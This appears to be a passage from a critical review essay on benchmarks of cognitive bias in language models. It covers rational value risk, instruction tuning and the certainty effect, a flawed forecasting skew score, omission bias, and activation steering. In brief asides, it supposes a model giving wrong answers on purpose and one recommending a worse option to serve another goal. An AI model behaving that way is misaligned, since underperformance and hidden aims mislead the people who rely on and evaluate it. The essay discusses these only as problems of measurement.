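Qian and He are concerned with the second sense. To separate irrationality from misaligned values, they propose a measure of how far a model's answers fall short of the best ones. It starts from a utility function, which gives every answer a value from 0 to 1:

rational value risk = expected utility of rational answers − expected utility of the model's answers.

A rational answer is the best that any setting of the model's parameters could produce. For mathematics and programming problems, Qian and He give a correct answer a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and assume that a rational model would always be correct. The risk on these tasks is therefore the model's error rate, so a model that solves 94 problems out of 100 has a risk of 0.06.

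One study followed Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it on preferences between pairs of answers, and the third rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct.

| Test | Risk after imitation | Risk after preference training | Risk after checked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
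| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.724 | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.602 |
| MathArena (recent, harder competitions) | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

On MathArena, GPT-5.5 had a risk of 0.431 and GPT-5.2 had a risk of 0.510. Qian and He conclude that alignment training reduces irrationality but doesn't remove it, and that reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder. A simpler reading is that training made Tülu better at mathematics, and that models make more mistakes on harder problems.

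Qian and He's voting experiment is better evidence of a gap between what a model can do and what it usually does. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each MATH problem 32 times and gave its most common answer, its risk was 0.212, compared with 0.451 when it answered twice. The model's parameters, and so any values it had learned, were the same in both cases. They describe the effect of temperature as small, but this model's risk on MATH rose from 0.344 to 0.530 as the temperature went from 0 to 1.

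Conversation has no correct answers, so Qian and He used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a stand-in for a rational model there. A smaller DeepSeek model judged whether each answer was better than one that people had preferred. On one set of conversations, the four models tested had risks between 0.122 and 0.221 with this judge, and between 0.034 and 0.119 when each model judged its own answers. Qian and He acknowledge that asking a judge more often reduces random error but not the judge's own bias.

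This standard of rationality relies on correct answers in mathematics and programming and on an AI judge's preferences in conversation, so it doesn't depend on any disputed finding about human bias. But the score by itself can't distinguish irrationality from misaligned values, because a model that gave wrong answers on purpose would have the same risk as one that couldn't solve the problems.

### Does training create the bias?

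Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then train it to follow instructions and be helpful. If the second stage created biases, they would be a side effect of trying to align the model.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found signs of this in models that are now obsolete. One of their tests measured the certainty effect. The control version offers a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment version offers a choice between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. People tend to choose the $4,000 option in the control version and the $3,000 option in the treatment version.

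The paper says that a rational agent maximises expected value, which is too strict a standard for cautious people. But the score measures the change between the two versions, and this has a better justification. If u is how much a sum is worth to somebody, and nothing is worth 0, taking the certain $3,000 implies

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000),

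so the same person should also choose the $3,000 option in the control. Expected utility theory rules out the switch however cautious the person is.

The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on this test, while text-davinci-003, a version trained on instructions and human feedback, scored 0.67. This means text-davinci-003 chose the $3,000 option 67 percentage points more often when it was certain than when it was not. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction training. The models also became more prone to belief bias, which means judging whether a conclusion follows logically partly by how believable it is. Results for a third bias were mixed.

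A bias score near zero is weak evidence that the earlier models were rational, because a model that picks at random also scores about zero. Instruction training may have made later models' answers systematic enough to show a bias.

The same group later revised its account in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which found that instruction training had lowered two of three bias scores in the model OLMo. They then trained OLMo and another model, T5, on both their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. A comparison using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported this.

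Thirty of the 32 tests came from Malberg and colleagues, so some of the answer keys are doubtful. That doesn't undermine the main result, because two models can share a pattern of responses whether or not the responses are errors. However, calling the pattern "bias" depends on the keys.

### A forecasting test that cannot detect optimism

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a side effect of alignment training in forecasts. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their score is

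skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with probabilities in percent. They call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic at −5.1 and −7.7.

The formula doesn't support those labels. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score.

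| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label under the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 15 | 70 | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 60 | 60 | +20 | Optimistic |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | Neither |

The score measures whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100. GPT-5.4-mini's estimates averaged about 57 and 56, so their total is too high, at about 113, but they are barely optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama note that this model inflates both estimates, yet they still list it as optimistic.

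The benchmark is a sound test of consistency. The probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100 percent if they cover every outcome, and no finding about people could change that. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether models are more consistent than people.

On this reading, comparing models before and after chat training is still useful. The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, so its probabilities became almost perfectly consistent on average, while Llama 3.1 70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. About 40 percent of the Llama model's answers before chat training were unreadable, so its starting score is uncertain. Alignment training can therefore make forecasts more or less coherent, depending on how a developer does it.

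### Models that advise doing nothing

In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked four models and 285 Americans to respond to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people. They also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Two further studies with new participants, one using everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found the omission bias again and also found a tendency to answer "no".

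The tendency to answer "no" violates a norm of consistency. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help, or, in the reworded question, do you stay on it rather than help? Answering "no" to both versions gives contradictory advice, whatever your moral view. On the Reddit dilemmas, this bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the models.

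Omission bias is harder to classify as an error. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, adopt Cheung and colleagues' definition and illustrate it with two scenarios about an injured deer. In the first, a friend will put the deer down only if you ask. In the second, the friend will do it unless you intervene. A model that would neither ask nor intervene counts as biased, because the deer lives in the first scenario and dies in the second.

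This is inconsistent only if the outcome is all that matters. Many moral philosophers think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, and someone with that view could reasonably decline both to order the killing and to stop it. The friend's decision may also be evidence that killing the deer is right. The answer key therefore depends on a disputed moral view. Cheung and colleagues' finding that models favour inaction more than people do would hold however that dispute is resolved, but calling it a bias needs a further argument.

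Lee and colleagues' results also show that judging a model by one such score can mislead. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions of 6.3 percent of the scenarios, the lowest rate of eight models, but it chose action in both versions of 22.7 percent, the highest rate. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the same outcome in both versions of 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with Gemini's 71 percent. The omission rates come from scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed, where they averaged about 30 percent, compared with about 17 percent in a random sample of all the scenarios.

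A model's tendency to answer "no" may reveal little about its moral judgment. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang behind CogBias) separated the possible causes in ten newer models by varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B.

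With step-by-step reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the order of the answers for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, appeared almost unbiased at −0.08. But with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, an effect of +0.42 that the usual comparison had hidden. When models stated their decisions in free text, the results largely agreed with separate ratings of each course of action, with a median correlation of 0.87.

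In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version and the psychology-trained Centaur did not. Training a model to behave as its developers and users wanted had apparently made it less like people. The evidence comes from a single family of models, but it fits the distinction between the two kinds of alignment well.

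### Pushing a model away from bias

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce bias in CogBias without retraining the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and took the average difference as the direction of the bias. They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

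new activations = old activations − α × bias direction,

where α sets the strength of the push. They tried 31 strengths at each of three layers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, with 100 samples for each family of bias. Relative to a starting score of 0.5, the best settings cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, to between 0.34 and 0.37.

Steering Llama away from biases lowered its average score on 25 tests of other abilities by less than one percentage point. Qwen's average fell 19.0 points when the researchers steered it away from judgment biases and 10.8 points when they steered it away from biases in processing information. For the other two families of bias, it fell by about a point at most. The two large drops occurred where Qwen needed steering roughly eight to ten times as strong.

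The headline figure is much less impressive beside a control experiment in which pushing the activations in random directions also reduced the bias scores. The learned directions did only 1.6 percent better, and a direction learned from one family of bias worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model, which could stop it from following a bias trigger without improving its reasoning. Choosing the best of 93 settings can also exaggerate the benefit unless researchers confirm it on new samples.

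The direction for judgment biases has a further problem, because the prompt meant to discourage bias included the claim that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance", but they often do. The planning test in the same dataset even counts a model as biased if it ignores how far similar projects overran. Steering towards this prompt could make a model neglect the evidence that the test requires it to use.

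### Training on a disputed answer

Training on a faulty answer key would make the fault part of the model, whereas steering stops when the researcher switches it off. A model trained on the key for the farmers and doctors would learn to discount a stethoscope and medical expertise as evidence that somebody is a doctor, so its score would rise as its reasoning got worse. Where the dispute is about risk or cooperation, training on one side's key would give the model a particular attitude to gambling or to other players, so the choice of key is a choice about values.

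An outdated human figure could mislead a developer who wants a model to simulate the public realistically. If the developer trained the model to reproduce the 50-point framing gap from 1981, the model would exaggerate the effect. The old figure wouldn't matter to a developer who only wanted to remove the framing effect.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that removing any cognitive bias requires choosing what should replace it. Their example is a self-driving car that is heading towards three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would keep going, but removing that bias would not make the car neutral, because turning is also a moral choice. They suggest that developers might keep the biases that work well in practice, but warn that somebody has to decide what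 counts as working well.

The argument is persuasive for dilemmas like this one and for omission bias, but it is weak when applied to plain inconsistency. If a model's probabilities of success and failure add up to 113 percent, correcting them does not favour anybody's values.

### From a score to harm

To connect a bias score with harm, researchers would have to show that the bias appears when people use the model for their own problems, that it changes what they do, and that the change leaves them worse off. The first condition may not hold, because people usually get advice in paragraphs, and Huang's results suggest that a bias found in one-word answers may not carry over to longer ones. Such a bias could matter more where software uses a model's bare "yes" or "no", for example to decide whether to block a message.

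Some evidence supports the second step. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can influence people's moral judgments without their noticing. But this research concerns advice in general, not the biases that benchmarks score. Maximilian Maier told Dolan that his study with Cheung and Lieder had not examined how users react to the models' advice, and that it is still unknown whether the biases sway people.

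None of the benchmark studies measured whether the biases they scored led to worse outcomes for users. Huang and colleagues predict harm in medical triage and financial forecasting, but they didn't test doctors or forecasters using the models. Their predictions may be right, but a shift of a few points on a management scenario doesn't show how many patients would get the wrong treatment.

An experiment could test whether a model's bias spreads to users and harms them. Researchers could collect real requests for advice and write a second version of each that changed only the framing. They would check that the model's recommendation depended on the version, then randomly assign each user to receive one of the two replies or no advice. Comparing the users' decisions would show whether the bias had spread to them. To show harm, the researchers would also need outcomes they could judge without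 the disputed norm, such as money lost on a project or a missed diagnosis.

Even then, harm would not prove that the model had the wrong values, since a well-meaning adviser can make the same mistakes. Evidence of misalignment would have to show, for example, that the model could identify the better option when asked directly but recommended the worse one when doing so served some other goal.
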